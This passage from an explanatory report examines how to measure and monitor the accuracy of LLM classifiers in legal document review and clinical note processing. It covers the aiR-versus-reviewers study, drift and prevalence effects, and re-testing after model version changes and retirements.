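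PIC/S would require a subject expert to define the criteria and the organisation to approve them before testing starts. The organisation would also have to document and investigate any failure. Ahmadia and colleagues also recommend a written plan, which can be a single page in a simple case. But they advise litigants to be careful about promising the other side a specific number, because document collections are unpredictable, and to include a way to change any number they do promise. A firm can follow both sets of advice by fixing its own pass mark before the test. If the classifier falls short, the firm can still negotiate with its opponent, as long as it discloses the original result.

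The plan should state the configuration, the collection, the number of relevant documents the sample needs, the measure, the type of interval and the pass mark. It should also state what happens if the interval includes the pass mark. The organisation might label a second batch of a preset size, using a stricter limit to allow for testing twice, or have people review the borderline documents.

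## What accuracy tests in law and healthcare have found

*Generative AI for Complex Document Review*, a June 2026 working paper from Redgrave LLP, compares aiR for Review with a team of human reviewers on the same documents. Redgrave's lawyers also tested the tool on a closed regulatory case. The two tests gave quite different figures, which shows how much a result depends on the documents, the threshold and the people who supply the labels.

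### One tool against 24 reviewers

The 45,004 documents came from the archive of the opioid manufacturer Mallinckrodt. A document counted as relevant only if it contained evidence of compliance with, violation of, or reckless disregard for federal rules on drug marketing and controlled substances. Keeling, who led the study, explains that mentioning opioids or sales activity was not enough, so reviewers had to apply a legal standard as well as recognise a topic.

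Redgrave ran one review with aiR for Review. The other was a TAR 2 review, in which 24 people spent seven business days working through a queue ordered by Relativity's active-learning software. An expert then labelled a random sample of 1,000 documents without seeing aiR's answers, and marked 73 relevant.

| | aiR for Review | Active learning with 24 reviewers |
|---|---|---|
| Relevant documents found | 64 of 73 | 47 of 73 |
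| Recall | 88% | 64% |
| 95% interval for recall | 78% to 93% | 53% to 74% |
| Precision | 29% | 39% |
| Elusion rate | 1% | 3% |
| Hours of human work | 18 | 1,123 |

The gap in recall is unlikely to be due to chance. If the two methods never missed the same document, aiR alone found 26 of the 73 documents and the reviewers alone found 9. Two equally good methods would produce a split that uneven less than 1% of the time. If they missed some of the same documents, chance is an even less likely explanation. But the 88% figure is uncertain by several points in each direction because it rests on only 73 documents.

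The tool saves fewer hours if people have to read the documents it marks relevant. aiR marked about 22% of the sample relevant, which would be about 10,000 documents in the whole collection. At an assumed 50 documents an hour, reading those would take 200 hours. That is still far less than 1,123 hours, but the readers would also wrongly reject some relevant documents, as the human reviewers in this test did.

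Relativity makes the software used in both reviews and distributes the working paper. Its *Putting Gen AI to the Test* calls the study independent. The human reviewers came from Cimplifi, which sells document review. Cimplifi's *Supporting a Data Driven Look at AI Accuracy in Document Review* (2026) describes the company as a neutral participant that hosted the data and ran the human review under Redgrave's supervision. The reviewers did not know they were part of a study, which is a strength of the design. Neither page says who paid for the work. Redgrave both ran the AI review and supervised the human one, so a repeat with a different firm in charge of each would be more convincing.

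Keeling and three colleagues summarised the study for Law.com under the title *Better Than TAR. Nearly Expert*. Neil Cameron, an analyst at the trade publication Legal IT Insider, accepts the result but thinks the title overstates it. In *Gen AI TAR*, he argues that the study shows an LLM beating one active-learning workflow, not TAR in general. The working paper includes the caveat that the 64% reflects this particular team and set-up. Cormack and Grossman's learning method roughly matched aiR, which supports Cameron's narrower reading.

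### How the reviewers' own check reported 100% recall

The human team also checked its work in the usual way, by sampling the documents it had set aside, and estimated its recall at 100%. But according to the expert's labels, the team had missed 26 of the 73 relevant documents in the random sample, or about 1,170 across the collection.

Cameron traces the discrepancy to relevant documents that reviewers had wrongly rejected, which a sample of unread documents cannot include. In active learning, the software also trains on those wrong labels.

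That training can lead the software to rank similar documents lower, so that nobody reads them. They could still appear in the discard sample, but if the people reading it share the misunderstanding that caused the first error, they will probably reject these documents too. The 100% figure was therefore, at best, evidence that the software had put the relevant documents in front of the reviewers, not that the reviewers had recognised them.

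### Ten changed labels

The expert re-read 151 documents with aiR's rationales. aiR had marked all 151 relevant, and he had not. He changed ten labels to relevant and six to borderline.

The reported recall of 88% is based on his original, blind labels, which is good practice. Counting the ten changes would improve the tool's scores only slightly, raising recall to 74 of 83 (89%) and precision from 29% to 33%.

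The changes matter more for judging the expert. If all ten were right, his blind labels had missed 10 of 83 relevant documents. Cameron points out that the expert would then have found only about 88% of them, the same share as aiR, the tool he was grading. He may have missed more, because nobody asked him to re-read the 767 documents that both he and aiR had rejected.

Keeling regards the ten changes as corrections. He stresses that the expert kept his original label in most cases, which counts against the idea that the expert simply deferred to aiR. Cameron objects that no second expert judged whether the rationales were correct or merely persuasive. The expert also did not see aiR's reasoning on documents that he had marked relevant and aiR had rejected, so he had no opportunity to change a correct label in response to it.

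Cameron is right that the study cannot settle this. It also lacks a comparison group. People change some of their labels on a second reading even without AI, as Grossman did when she re-read her own decisions. Redgrave could have given the expert rationales for only half of the 151 documents. The difference between the two halves in how often the expert changed his mind would have measured the effect of the rationales.

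### A closed subpoena case

Keeling, Mangum and colleagues, in *Prompting Change with GenAI in Large-Scale Document Review*, tested aiR on 1,600 documents from a case in which a company had answered a regulator's subpoena. A draft of the article reported 89% recall and 85% precision. The final version, in the *Journal of Technology Law & Policy*'s *13th Annual UF Law E-Discovery Conference* issue (2026), reports 83.9% recall and 84.7% precision. The researchers understood that aiR was then using the May 2024 version of GPT-4o, which is now an old model.

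The lawyers adapted their prompt from the instructions that human reviewers had received in the original case, and refined it on two batches of 50 documents. In the first batch aiR leaned too heavily on certain industry terms. In the second it did the same with a single keyword. The final test then gave these results:

| aiR's answer | Documents | Of these, relevant according to the lawyers |
|---|---|---|
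| Relevant | 554 | 469 |
| Borderline | 368 | 69 |
| Not relevant | 600 | 10 |
| Junk (no useful content) | 62 | 2 |
| Error | 16 | 9 |
| Total | 1,600 | 559 |

The recall of 83.9% (469 of 559) treats every borderline document as rejected. If the firm also produced the borderline documents, recall would rise to 96.2% and precision would fall to 58.4%. Most of the tool's misses were therefore borderline documents, and only ten were confident rejections.

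That suggests that having people read all 368 borderline documents would work better than using either of these thresholds. About one in five of those documents would be relevant. With perfect readers, the combined process would have 96% recall and 86% precision. Real readers would do somewhat worse, but they would have to read less than a quarter of the full set.

People should also read the documents on which the tool returns an error. The tool failed on 26 documents at first. A second run resolved ten of these errors, and a third resolved none. More than half of the remaining 16 documents were relevant, so a rule that counted errors as "not relevant" would have misclassified most of them.

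The interval for recall is 80.6% to 86.7% if the 1,600 documents are treated as a simple random sample. It is narrow because the sample contained 559 relevant documents. But the team stratified the sample by custodian and document type, and the article gives no weights, so the figures describe the sample better than they describe the company's whole collection.

The test also left out about 6% of the documents because they had no readable text, or too little or too much for the tool. If those documents were relevant as often as the others and nobody read them, recall over all relevant documents would be about 79%.

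The reference labels have weaknesses too. Two lawyers who had led the original review divided the 1,600 documents between them, so no document had two independent labels from which to measure their agreement. They were told not to defer to aiR's answers or the earlier human labels, a weaker safeguard than hiding both. They had also settled the disagreements that shaped the prompt, so the prompt may reflect their particular reading of the subpoena, and a third lawyer might have scored its results lower.

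The *Journal of Technology Law & Policy* article also states that aiR found relevant documents about as well as the original reviewers, with fewer false positives. It gives no recall or precision for those reviewers, so readers cannot check the comparison.

### Why precision was 85% in one case and 29% in the other

aiR's measured precision was much higher in the subpoena case than in the opioid test, but the two results are not directly comparable. The opioid figures count borderline documents as relevant, and only 7.3% of the documents in that test were relevant, compared with 35% in the subpoena sample.

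| | Subpoena case, borderline excluded | Subpoena case, borderline included | Opioid test, borderline included |
|---|---|---|---|
| Share of documents that are relevant | 35% | 35% | 7.3% |
| Recall | 84% | 96% | 88% |
| Precision | 85% | 58% | 29% |
| Share of irrelevant documents wrongly marked | 8% | 37% | 17% |

The last two columns use nearly the same threshold. Precision was half as high in the opioid test as in the subpoena case, even though aiR wrongly marked a much smaller share of the irrelevant documents. Precision was lower because so few of the opioid test's documents were relevant. If only 7.3% of the documents in the subpoena case had been relevant, and aiR had made errors at the same rates, its precision there would have been about 17%.

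*Beyond the Bar* describes an earlier test, in a live legal case, that gave GPT-4 and GPT-4 Turbo the written instructions lawyers prepare for human reviewers. Keeling and colleagues quote its results as 96% recall and 60% precision, without any tuning for that case. They do not quote the share of documents that were relevant, so the precision figure cannot be compared with the others.

The models, prompts, documents and legal criteria all differed between these tests, so nobody can tell from them which factor made recall higher or lower. They are good evidence that an LLM can find a large majority of relevant documents in a lawsuit, but a firm with a new case cannot use them to predict whether its own recall will be 84% or 96%, or outside that range.

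### Weak results on individual issues

Lawyers often need to know which issue a document concerns, as well as whether it is relevant. In the subpoena case, Keeling and colleagues had aiR apply ten issue labels to the 1,600 documents. The percentages below come from the article's detailed counts for three of those labels.

| | Issue 1 | Issue 3 | Issue 8 | All three |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Documents aiR marked | 93 | 100 | 50 | 243 |
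| Correctly marked | 17 | 64 | 50 | 131 |
| Relevant documents missed | 0 | 8 | 11 | 19 |
| Recall | 100% | 89% | 82% | 87% |
| Precision | 18% | 64% | 100% | 54% |

(The article's own table gives recall as 64% for issue 3 and 75% for issue 8, which do not match its counts. For issue 3 it seems to have swapped recall and precision.)

The combined precision of 54% is not representative of any of the three issues, so a lawyer who relied on it would trust the labels for issue 1 far too much and check those for issue 8 more than necessary.

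Issue 1 covered only documents from 2023. The tool reads a document's text but not its metadata, a separate record of details such as date and author. It therefore marked documents from other years as relevant if they were on the right subject. A better prompt might not have fixed this, but the team could have filtered the documents by date first.

Document format caused other failures. Many of the documents for issue 5 were spreadsheets and charts, which were easier to understand on the page than as extracted text. The company's workpapers were even harder for the tool. They included templates that it could not distinguish from completed forms, and checklists whose ticks disappeared when software extracted the text. Each workpaper also had a cover page that gave its context, but the tool treated it as a separate document. After trying aiR on 50 workpapers, the team decided not to run it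 on the other 150 in the sample.

A different legal team found some of the same limits in EDRM's case study. The tool did well on issues that required understanding a document's content, and less well on those that combined several conditions or depended on a date. The team had to add conventional searches for some issues. eDiscovery Today's *Effectively Organizing Documents with GenAI* (2025) quotes the team as reporting that issue 5 needed additional searches, and that issues 8 and 9 needed both additional searches and narrowing.

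Some of aiR's apparent failures in the subpoena case were mistakes by the human reviewers. For issue 8, aiR marked only 47 of the 101 documents that the original reviewers had marked, a recall of 47% against their labels. When the two senior lawyers checked the other 54, they upheld only 11 of the reviewers' labels, which raised aiR's recall to 82%. Across all ten issues, the lawyers sided entirely with aiR on 44% of the disputed documents, entirely with the reviewers on 33%, and partly with each on the rest. They checked only disagreements, so any mistakes that aiR and the reviewers shared went uncorrected.

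High overall agreement can also hide a failing category. On issue 9, aiR and the original reviewers gave the same answer for 97% of the documents, but nearly all of those were documents that neither had marked. Of the 61 documents that at least one of them had marked, both had marked seven.

### Social circumstances in clinical notes

Accuracy can also vary between categories when a hospital uses one system to look for many things at once. *Adaptive auditing of AI systems with anytime-valid guarantees* (Zhou, Vossler and colleagues, 2026) examines a pipeline that extracts social circumstances that affect patients' health, such as housing or employment, from clinical notes. On 81 notes and 28 categories, the pipeline agreed with the reference labels 88% of the time, but agreement in individual categories ranged from 58% to 100%.

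If the test scored every note on every category, the average agreement of 88% means more than three wrong answers per note. In the weakest category, the pipeline would have been wrong on about 34 of the 81 notes. The interval for that category's agreement would run from 47% to 68%, so agreement would probably still be low in a larger sample.

The 100% result is harder to interpret, because agreement also counts notes in which a circumstance is absent. If only five of the 81 notes recorded the circumstance, the confidence interval for recall would start at 57%, even though the pipeline found all five. In that case, a pipeline that never marked the circumstance would still reach 94% agreement. A hospital needs to know how many true cases each category contained and how many of them the pipeline found.

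The performance of the models that Mukherjee and colleagues tested also varied widely from one condition to another. For multiple sclerosis notes, Hier and colleagues reported an average recall that gives rare and common features equal weight. They used only 100 notes, so recall for a feature present in five of them would be based on just five cases.

Testing a few carefully chosen notes would find some of the weak categories with less work, but it would not measure recall. Zhou and colleagues note that developers often test a system on 10 to 50 selected cases. Such a test can reveal a group of documents on which the system performs badly, but if it reveals none, the tester may have chosen the wrong cases. For the first test set in EDRM's case study, an expert picked 10 to 15 documents per issue. The set was useful for improving the prompts, as the team intended, but it was too small and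 selective to show how many relevant documents the prompts would miss.

A result from one hospital also may not hold at another, because categories can have local definitions, as pneumonia did in Martin and colleagues' prompt. The second hospital would need its own labelled sample, with enough true cases in each category that affects patients' care.

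## The ways accuracy can fall after deployment

A classifier that passed its baseline test can become less accurate months later, even if nobody at the organisation changes it. Degradation is a fall in accuracy on the documents the classifier now receives. Drift is any change over time in the documents, the classifier's outputs, or the link between a text and its correct label, whether or not it reduces accuracy.

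Documents can drift without a classifier becoming less accurate. In *Impression-regularized finetuning enables small language models to extract cervical spine fractures*, Hu, Lin and colleagues (2026) trained small language models on one hospital's 2017 reports of neck scans and tested them on 7,503 reports from the next five years. The share of reports with a fracture fell from 11.0% to 8.9%, and the length and vocabulary of the reports changed. The models stayed accurate, and one had an average F1 score of 0.89 across 90-day windows. But each window contained only about 33 reports with a fracture, so a decline of a point or two could have gone unnoticed.

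Outputs can also change while overall accuracy stays the same. *Temporal Stability and Few-Shot Prompting in Math Task Assessment* (2026) reports a test in which two AI tools classified the same twelve maths tasks twice, seven weeks apart. Google's Gemini, which was updated in between, had the same overall accuracy both times but classified a different set of tasks correctly. Twelve tasks are too few to show how common this is.

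Accuracy can fall even if the documents and the criteria stay the same. Suppose a new model version replaces the one in the earlier 100,000-document example. It finds 1,400 relevant documents instead of 1,600, and wrongly marks 1,000 others as relevant instead of 800. Recall falls from 80% to 70% and precision from 67% to 58%, but the classifier still marks 2,400 documents relevant, so anyone monitoring only that total would miss the decline.

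### The documents change

In a lawsuit, the documents often change because the team adds a custodian. Suppose a classifier finds 80% of the 2,000 relevant emails from a company's managers. The team then adds a trader who writes in slang and abbreviations, and the classifier finds only half of the trader's 500 relevant messages. Overall recall drops to 74%, although recall on the managers' emails is unchanged. ACEDS lists the late addition of dissimilar documents among the problems that can affect a TAR 2 review. New scanning software can also lower recall if it misreads words that the old software read correctly.

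In a hospital, a new note template might move the diagnosis into a field the classifier never receives. AI scribes change notes in a less obvious way. *Ambient AI Scribes as Emerging Infrastructure in the Learning Health System* cites cases in which scribes added examination details that were not part of the visit or left out important symptoms. If a scribe omits a symptom and the classifier marks it absent, the classifier has read the note correctly but is wrong about the patient. Experts who label the same note will make the same mistake, so an audit based on notes alone can't detect this kind of decline.

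### Relevant documents become rarer

Precision can fall sharply when relevant documents become rarer, even if the classifier's recall and specificity stay the same. For example, if a classifier has 90% recall and 95% specificity, and the share of documents that are relevant falls from 10% to 2%, its precision falls from about 67% to 27%.

| | 10% relevant | 2% relevant |
|---|---|---|
| Relevant documents found | 900 | 180 |
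| Relevant documents missed | 100 | 20 |
| Other documents wrongly marked | 450 | 490 |
| Precision | 67% | 27% |
| Elusion rate | 1.2% | 0.2% |
| Plain accuracy | 94.5% | 94.9% |

People who read the marked documents used to see two correct marks for every wrong one, and now see nearly three wrong marks for every correct one, even though the elusion rate and overall accuracy have both improved. Precision has fallen but recall has not, so rewording the prompt to remove false positives could cause the classifier to miss more relevant documents.

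This can happen to a law firm that first reviews documents from the executives at the centre of a dispute, then moves on to those from employees who were barely involved. A hospital looking for influenza will see the same change between winter and summer. The example assumes that recall and specificity stay constant, but they may not, because the few summer cases may also be less typical.

The same arithmetic applies when an organisation moves from a test set with many relevant documents to everyday use, where such documents are rarer. In *HALLMARK*, Kim, Brendel and Reizinger (2026) tested programs that check whether the references in scientific papers are real. Just over half of the references in their main test set were fabricated, and about 92% of Gemini 2.5 Pro's flags were correct. If 2% of references were fabricated, which they consider realistic for conference submissions, only about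 16% of its flags would be correct.

### The meaning of the category changes

The definition of a category can change even when the documents don't. Suppose a request covers pricing in the United States, and a firm's classifier finds 1,600 of the 2,000 relevant documents. The parties then extend the request to Canada, which makes another 500 documents relevant. The classifier, still using the old prompt, finds none of these, so its recall falls from 80% to 64%. If the firm re-runs its fixed test set, it will still get 80%, because the labels in that set also follow the old request. The firm has to update the labels as well as the prompt.

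Medical categories change when professional bodies revise their definitions. Yousef, Attia and colleagues (2026), in *High Time for Pathology AI*, note that the criteria for grading and staging tumours keep changing. If a prompt asks for "advanced cancer" without defining it, the model may use an old definition. Guan, Jin and colleagues (2026), in *Large Language Models Lack Temporal Awareness of Medical Knowledge*, wrote 721 multiple-choice questions on points where clinical guidelines had changed. GPT-5, now an old model, chose the current recommendation 71% of the time and the outdated one 15% of the time. When asked what an earlier guideline had recommended, models were between a quarter and just over half as accurate as they were on current guidelines.

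It is therefore safer to write the full definition into the prompt. But the prompt won't change when the guideline does, so a named person needs to track revisions to the guideline and update the prompt. A hospital sorting notes from several years may need a separate prompt for each version of the definition.

### A new kind of document fits no category

An LLM will usually choose one of the categories in its prompt, even when none fits. A law firm might write a prompt for classifying emails that asks whether the author approved a payment. If the client then supplies automatic transcripts of meetings with eight speakers, the question has no clear answer because a transcript has no single author. In early 2020, a hospital classifier that sorted pneumonia notes into "bacterial", "influenza" and "other" would have put the first COVID-19 cases under "other", along with other rare causes.

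A "none of these" option gives the classifier a label for documents that fit no category. You et al. recommend having an LLM group the documents by topic, without preset categories, while the classifier is in development, then comparing those topics with the planned categories. An organisation could repeat this after deployment to look for topics that the categories don't cover.

### The model, the software or the people change

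A vendor can replace a model without telling its customers, and an organisation can detect the change only by re-testing. Kim and colleagues ran Claude Opus 4.7 through an intermediary service in May and again in September. The share of genuine references that it wrongly flagged rose from 7.2% to 15.4%, although the model's name had not changed.

The software around the model can cause errors too. In the subpoena case, checklists lost their ticks when software extracted the text. After an update, a law firm's extraction software could start dropping ticks from forms it previously handled correctly. A hospital's record system might begin sending a patient's whole history instead of the latest note. If that history exceeds the model's length limit, the system may cut off the part that matters.

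When people check a classifier's outputs, overall accuracy also depends on how well they do it. Suppose a classifier finds 90% of the relevant documents and lawyers correctly keep 95% of those, so overall recall is about 86%. If a new team keeps only 75%, recall falls to about 68%, although the classifier has not changed. ACEDS lists reviewer turnover and mid-review changes to the instructions as possible causes of low recall. *Large language models require a new form of oversight* (Kellogg, Ye and colleagues, 2026) warns that hospital staff who check AI outputs may come to rely on them too much and lose their own skill. For example, a nurse who reads every flagged note at first may later approve them all without reading them.

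A new labeller can also make accuracy appear to fall. If the person labelling the audit sample takes a broader view of relevance than the last one did, measured recall will drop even if the classifier works as well as before. Having both people label some of the same documents would reveal the difference.

### Should an organisation expect decline?

According to You and colleagues, decline is inevitable, but most of the measurements supporting this view come from older kinds of model. In *Temporal quality degradation in AI models* (2022), Vela, Sharp and colleagues tested four conventional types of model on 32 datasets covering weather, share prices, flight delays and waits for hospital examinations. They trained each model on one year of data, tested it on data from a randomly chosen later period, and compared its error with the error at the time of training. After thousands of these simulations,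 they found degradation in 91% of the 128 combinations of model and dataset.

The study used datasets chosen for their lack of abrupt changes, so an organisation cannot assume that stable-looking data will keep a model accurate. Visible drift did not reliably predict decline either. Some models stayed accurate for years although the data had shifted, and on one dataset a neural network failed after a year of good performance while a simpler model remained reliable. All the models predicted numbers from numerical data rather than classifying text, so a law firm or hospital cannot use the 91% figure to estimate how likely its LLM classifier is to decline.

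Conventional medical models also decline at different rates. *Adversarial Drift-Aware Predictive Transfer* (2026) reports a two-year decline of 11.5% for a model trained on a single year's records, and 2.64% for a model designed to resist drift. *Keeping Medical AI Healthy and Trustworthy* (2025) describes models that predicted kidney injury. After nine years, they still ranked patients by risk about as well as before, but their predicted probabilities no longer matched how often injuries occurred. A threshold chosen at the start would then flag too many or too few patients.

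Kellogg and colleagues argue that changes in a patient population affect LLMs differently from conventional models. A conventional model learns from labelled records of one population and always overfits that population to some extent, so it gets worse as the population changes. An LLM used in a hospital was not trained on that hospital's patients or for its task. Most clinical text already differs from the LLM's training data, so a change in the patients does not move the text away from data the model was fitted to. They conclude that inevitable decline "cannot be assumed", though they still expect an LLM to behave differently across populations in ways that are hard to predict. The article proposes a framework and presents no new measurements.

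Kellogg and colleagues' account of conventional models is slightly too strong, since 9% of Vela's combinations showed no degradation. Their claim about LLMs is right about the model but less so about the classifier, because people adjust the prompt and threshold on local documents and so fit the configuration to them to some degree. Kellogg and colleagues accept this, and say that the risk of overfitting has moved from the model's training to its prompts and workflows.

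Some organisations also train an LLM further on their own records, and a model fitted this way might lose accuracy faster than one with no local training. In the hospital that Hu and colleagues studied, local training did little visible harm over five years. The smaller, locally trained model averaged an F1 of 0.89 across the windows, almost the same as the 0.90 of a larger model used without extra training.

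An LLM's training data ends at a certain date, and *Asking For An Old Friend* (2026), a paper on how LLMs answer questions about statutes, cites earlier findings that language models do worse on text written after that date. In a test by Kim and colleagues, nearly all the genuine references in the main test set were to papers from 2021 to 2023, and GPT-5.1 wrongly flagged 41% of them. It wrongly flagged 76% of genuine references to papers from 2024 and 2025. Two newer Claude models showed almost no change, perhaps because they had seen the later papers in training. Guan and colleagues found that models were gradually less accurate on more recent guidelines, with no sharp drop at the end of their training data.

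These tests mostly measure what a model retained from training, whereas a classifier is given the document it has to classify. It needs little recent knowledge to identify an email about a price increase, but some to recognise a drug launched last year. Hu and colleagues' results can't show how much a lack of recent knowledge matters, because the models they tested were released after the last of their reports.

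Even if every premise were true, the argument would rule out only one reason to expect decline, that the documents now differ from the data the model was fitted to. Precision will still fall when relevant documents become rarer, and a prompt will still be out of date after someone amends a request. An organisation therefore has no basis for assuming that its LLM classifier will decline steadily, but it has several reasons to keep checking its accuracy.

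### Monitoring capabilities instead of tasks

Kellogg and colleagues also propose grouping tasks by the capability each one needs, such as summarisation, translation or classification, and combining the monitoring results within each group. A hospital may use one LLM for dozens of tasks, and they consider it impractical to monitor each task separately. In their hypothetical example, a hospital uses an LLM to summarise hospital stays, draft visit notes and write discharge instructions, and staff occasionally report missing information in all three. The hospital notices the problem only when it combines the reports, and it then finds that the errors occur when the input is too long.

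Combining error counts from several tasks can make a shared fault easier to detect. Suppose staff check 200 outputs from each of three tasks every month and normally find errors in 2% of them. If the rate doubles to 4% in all three tasks, staff will find about eight errors in each. A single task would produce eight or more errors in about one month in 20 even at the normal rate, so nobody would be alarmed. At that same rate, a combined total of 24 or more would occur in less than 0.2% of months.

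Combining results across tasks makes a fault in only one of them harder to detect. Suppose a hospital runs ten classification tasks with 90% recall and checks 20 relevant notes for each task every month. Recall in one task then falls to 60%. Across all ten tasks, the classifiers now find 174 of the 200 relevant notes instead of 180. If recall were still 90%, a result that low would occur by chance in about one month in ten. In the faulty task alone, the classifier finds 12 of 20 notes instead of 18, which would occur by chance less than 0.1% of the time. An improvement in another task could also offset the decline and leave the combined figure unchanged.

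Pooled monitoring is suited to problems with the model or the software, which can affect many tasks at once, but poorly suited to an amended request or a revised definition, which usually affects only one. Kellogg and colleagues list classification as one capability, whose uses include sorting patients' messages and assigning billing codes. But two classification tasks may share little beyond the form of the answer, and a model can do well on one and badly on the other, as the Llama models did with hypertension and drug abuse.

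Kellogg and colleagues make an exception for very high-risk uses, such as a model that recommends treatment without a person checking the recommendation. They say these uses will probably still need human oversight and their own monitoring. They expect such uses to be a minority, and leave each organisation to decide which ones qualify. They also say that pooled monitoring does not replace the initial evaluation.

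A classifier needs its own monitoring if nobody reads the documents it rejects and a miss could do serious harm. That would include a hospital classifier that decides which notes a specialist never sees, and could include one that makes the final decision on which documents to produce in a lawsuit. For less critical tasks, an organisation can record the task, the model version and the result of every check, then use the same labels to calculate figures for each task and for all tasks combined. The combined figure takes almost no extra work, but a task with only a few checks a month will still have too little data to reveal a fault that affects only that task.

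## Re-testing after a change of model, prompt or software

A baseline test measures one configuration on one collection, so its result may no longer hold if either changes. Ahmadia and colleagues list three reasons to validate again: new criteria in the prompt, an updated model, and a substantial change in the documents. New text-extraction software and a new decision threshold are also reasons to validate again, because either can change labels even when the model and prompt stay the same.

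The main tool for re-testing is a fixed test set of labelled documents that the organisation runs through the classifier again after each change, though this method doesn't suit every case.

| What changed | What to run |
|---|---|
| Model version | The fixed test set, then the new version alongside the old one |
| Prompt wording | The fixed test set, provided the prompt writer has not seen it |
| Decision threshold | Nothing new if the team saved the scores: recalculate recall and precision from them |
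| Text extraction | The fixed test set, starting from the original files, because saved plain text bypasses the new software |
| Document population | A fresh random sample, because the old set contains none of the new documents |

Rewording a prompt can change results as much as replacing the model. In *Decoding Complications*, which used GPT-5.4 to classify free-text entries in a stroke registry, a second version of the prompt raised recall from 83.3% to 92.9% and lowered precision from 95.3% to 91.9%. Both results come from the development set, so the gain may be smaller on new entries. A registry would probably welcome higher recall at lower precision, but a law firm that hands over documents without reading them might not.

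An organisation can test its own changes before making them, as long as the IT department tells the people responsible for the classifier. Vendors announce some model changes, which gives the organisation a deadline for re-testing, but they make others without notice.

### Pinning a version, and what happens when it retires

Pinning means requesting one dated version of a model, such as the GPT-4o version of November 20, 2024, instead of a general name that the vendor can redirect to another version. Google, for example, offers "auto-updated" names that point to its latest stable Gemini model. These are convenient for a chatbot but unsuitable for a classifier whose recall was measured on a particular version.

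Microsoft Azure offers three upgrade settings for standard deployments. The first moves the classifier to each new default model version, with at least two weeks' notice. The second keeps the current version until it retires, then upgrades. The third never upgrades, so the classifier stops working on the retirement date. For regulated work the third is usually the best choice, because an outage is easier to notice than a change in recall. A hospital that chooses it needs staff who can sort documents themselves if the replacement isn't ready.

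Automatic upgrades can also leave customers no chance to run a local test first. Microsoft upgrades deployments region by region, sometimes before customers in a region can get the new version separately. When one version of GPT-4o retired on March 31, 2026, Microsoft moved standard deployments on its US government cloud to GPT-4.1 where a matching offering existed.

Pinned versions don't last long, and a lawsuit can easily outlast the notice that OpenAI or Anthropic gives before retiring one. OpenAI promises at least six months' notice for generally available models, unless safety or compliance concerns require less, but preview models may get only two weeks. On October 14, 2026, it announced that the remaining versions of GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 would shut down three months later, on January 14, 2027. In *Model deprecations*, Anthropic promises at least 60 days' notice for publicly released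 models, and it gave exactly 60 days for Claude Opus 4.5.

The organisation may be unable to carry its settings over to the replacement model. Anthropic removed the temperature setting from the October 21, 2026 version of its API, and requests that include it now return an error. Customers who fine-tuned an OpenAI model on their own documents lose the fine-tuned model when OpenAI shuts down the underlying one. From January 6, 2027, customers will no longer be able to fine-tune a new one through OpenAI's self-serve service.

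Pinning also fixes only the model's name. Kim and colleagues found that the rate of false flags doubled between May and September, although the name stayed the same. Sometimes the organisation's own systems hide the version. In *Evaluation of Large Language Models for Structured Data Extraction*, Chen, Maddali and colleagues (2026) reached OpenAI's commercial models through their hospital's gateway, which selected the exact version and did not report it with the answers.

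An organisation can avoid retirement dates by downloading an open-weight model, one whose files the developer publishes, and running it on its own computers. Chen and colleagues did this with two OpenAI models and recorded exactly which copies they used. Both were about as accurate on 100 clinic notes as the best commercial models tested. The organisation then has to maintain the hardware and still re-test when it changes the software that runs the model.

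### How newer versions change the labels

In the best-known case, from 2023, Lingjiao Chen, Matei Zaharia and James Zou asked different versions of GPT-4 whether numbers were prime. According to *Same Name, Moving Target* (Zhang, 2026), accuracy fell from 84% with the March version to 51% with the June version.

Computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor objected that the model's usual answer had changed but its ability had not. The first version of the study had tested only prime numbers, so when the model switched from usually answering "prime" to usually answering "not prime", it seemed to have lost a skill it may never have had. A model that always gives the same answer scores 50% on a test with equal numbers of primes and non-primes, which is close to the June figure.

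A law firm's classifier may miss more relevant emails after a change because it has become worse at telling them apart from irrelevant ones, or because it labels emails "not relevant" more readily. Recall falls in both cases, but a new prompt or threshold may correct a shift towards one label and is less likely to make up for a lost ability.

*The Impact of Backbone Evolution on LLM-Based Relevance Assessments* (Yu, Zuccon and Leelanupab, 2026) tested 23 model versions with two unchanged prompts. The models graded passages from 0 to 3 for relevance to search queries, and the study measured how often their grades exactly matched human ones. With the simpler prompt, replacing GPT-4o Mini with GPT-5 Mini reduced exact matches from 56% to 36% on one set of queries and from 60% to 39% on another. With the second prompt, which made the model work through a list of questions about each passage,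 the same upgrade slightly increased exact matches.

The paper says that, with the simpler prompt, that upgrade lost 28% of the older model's correct grades. A loss of that size could not produce a drop of 20 points or more, but the figures fit if the 28% is a share of all grades. In that case, GPT-5 Mini got wrong nearly half of what its predecessor had got right. Losses between close releases were far smaller, at 2.3% from Gemini 3.7 Flash to 3.8 Flash. A classifier with only two labels would probably lose less, since a shift from grade 2 to grade 3 would not matter.

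An upgrade that improves overall accuracy can still introduce errors on documents or questions the old model got right. *No Universal Signal Predicts Sample-Level LLM Regression under Version Updates* (2026) tested five updates of open models on 3,000 multiple-choice questions. Accuracy rose in four of the five, but each update caused errors on between 217 and 365 questions that the previous version had answered correctly.

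Chen and colleagues found a similar result with medical notes when they tested 12 models on ten yes-or-no questions about lung disease. Claude 3.5 Sonnet had a recall of 91%, while its successor, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, had a recall of 80%. Precision rose slightly, from 95% to 96%. Both models are now old. The team had tuned the prompts on GPT-4o and accessed the two Claude models through different gateways, so the change of model may not explain the whole gap. Whatever the cause, a hospital that had upgraded under those conditions would have missed more than twice as many true cases.

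Newer models are often better on average. *Benchmarking Open-Source Large Language Models for Breast Ultrasound Report Processing* found that later releases generally scored higher, but models released in the same period differed so much that it recommends freezing the version and re-evaluating before any upgrade. Successive updates can also have opposite effects. In *LLM Judges as Raters* (2026), which had models grade essays, agreement with human graders rose from Claude Sonnet 4 to 4.5, then fell from 4.5 to 4.6 by more than it had risen.

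A new version may also need a new threshold. In *LLM-as-a-Judge Version Shift* (Zhang and Yang, 2026), two versions of Mistral Small scored the same research proposals, and 59% of the proposals in the top-scoring 30% changed. The average score showed only a shift towards leniency, not this change in the top group. About 93% of the scores were tied at one value, so no cut-off could have separated the proposals well.

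### Building and keeping a fixed test set

A fixed test set needs enough relevant documents to show a change in recall, so it usually needs a higher share of them than the collection has. It should cover each important type of document and include borderline cases and documents the classifier has got wrong before. A set chosen this way can show that one version does better than another, but recall on the set doesn't estimate recall on the whole collection. A team that wants both the comparison and the estimate can keep a random sample as well as the hand-picked set, and report the results separately.

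The team should save each version's answers along with the human labels. Once a vendor retires a version, nobody outside the vendor can run it again, so the team will need the saved answers to compare it with later versions.

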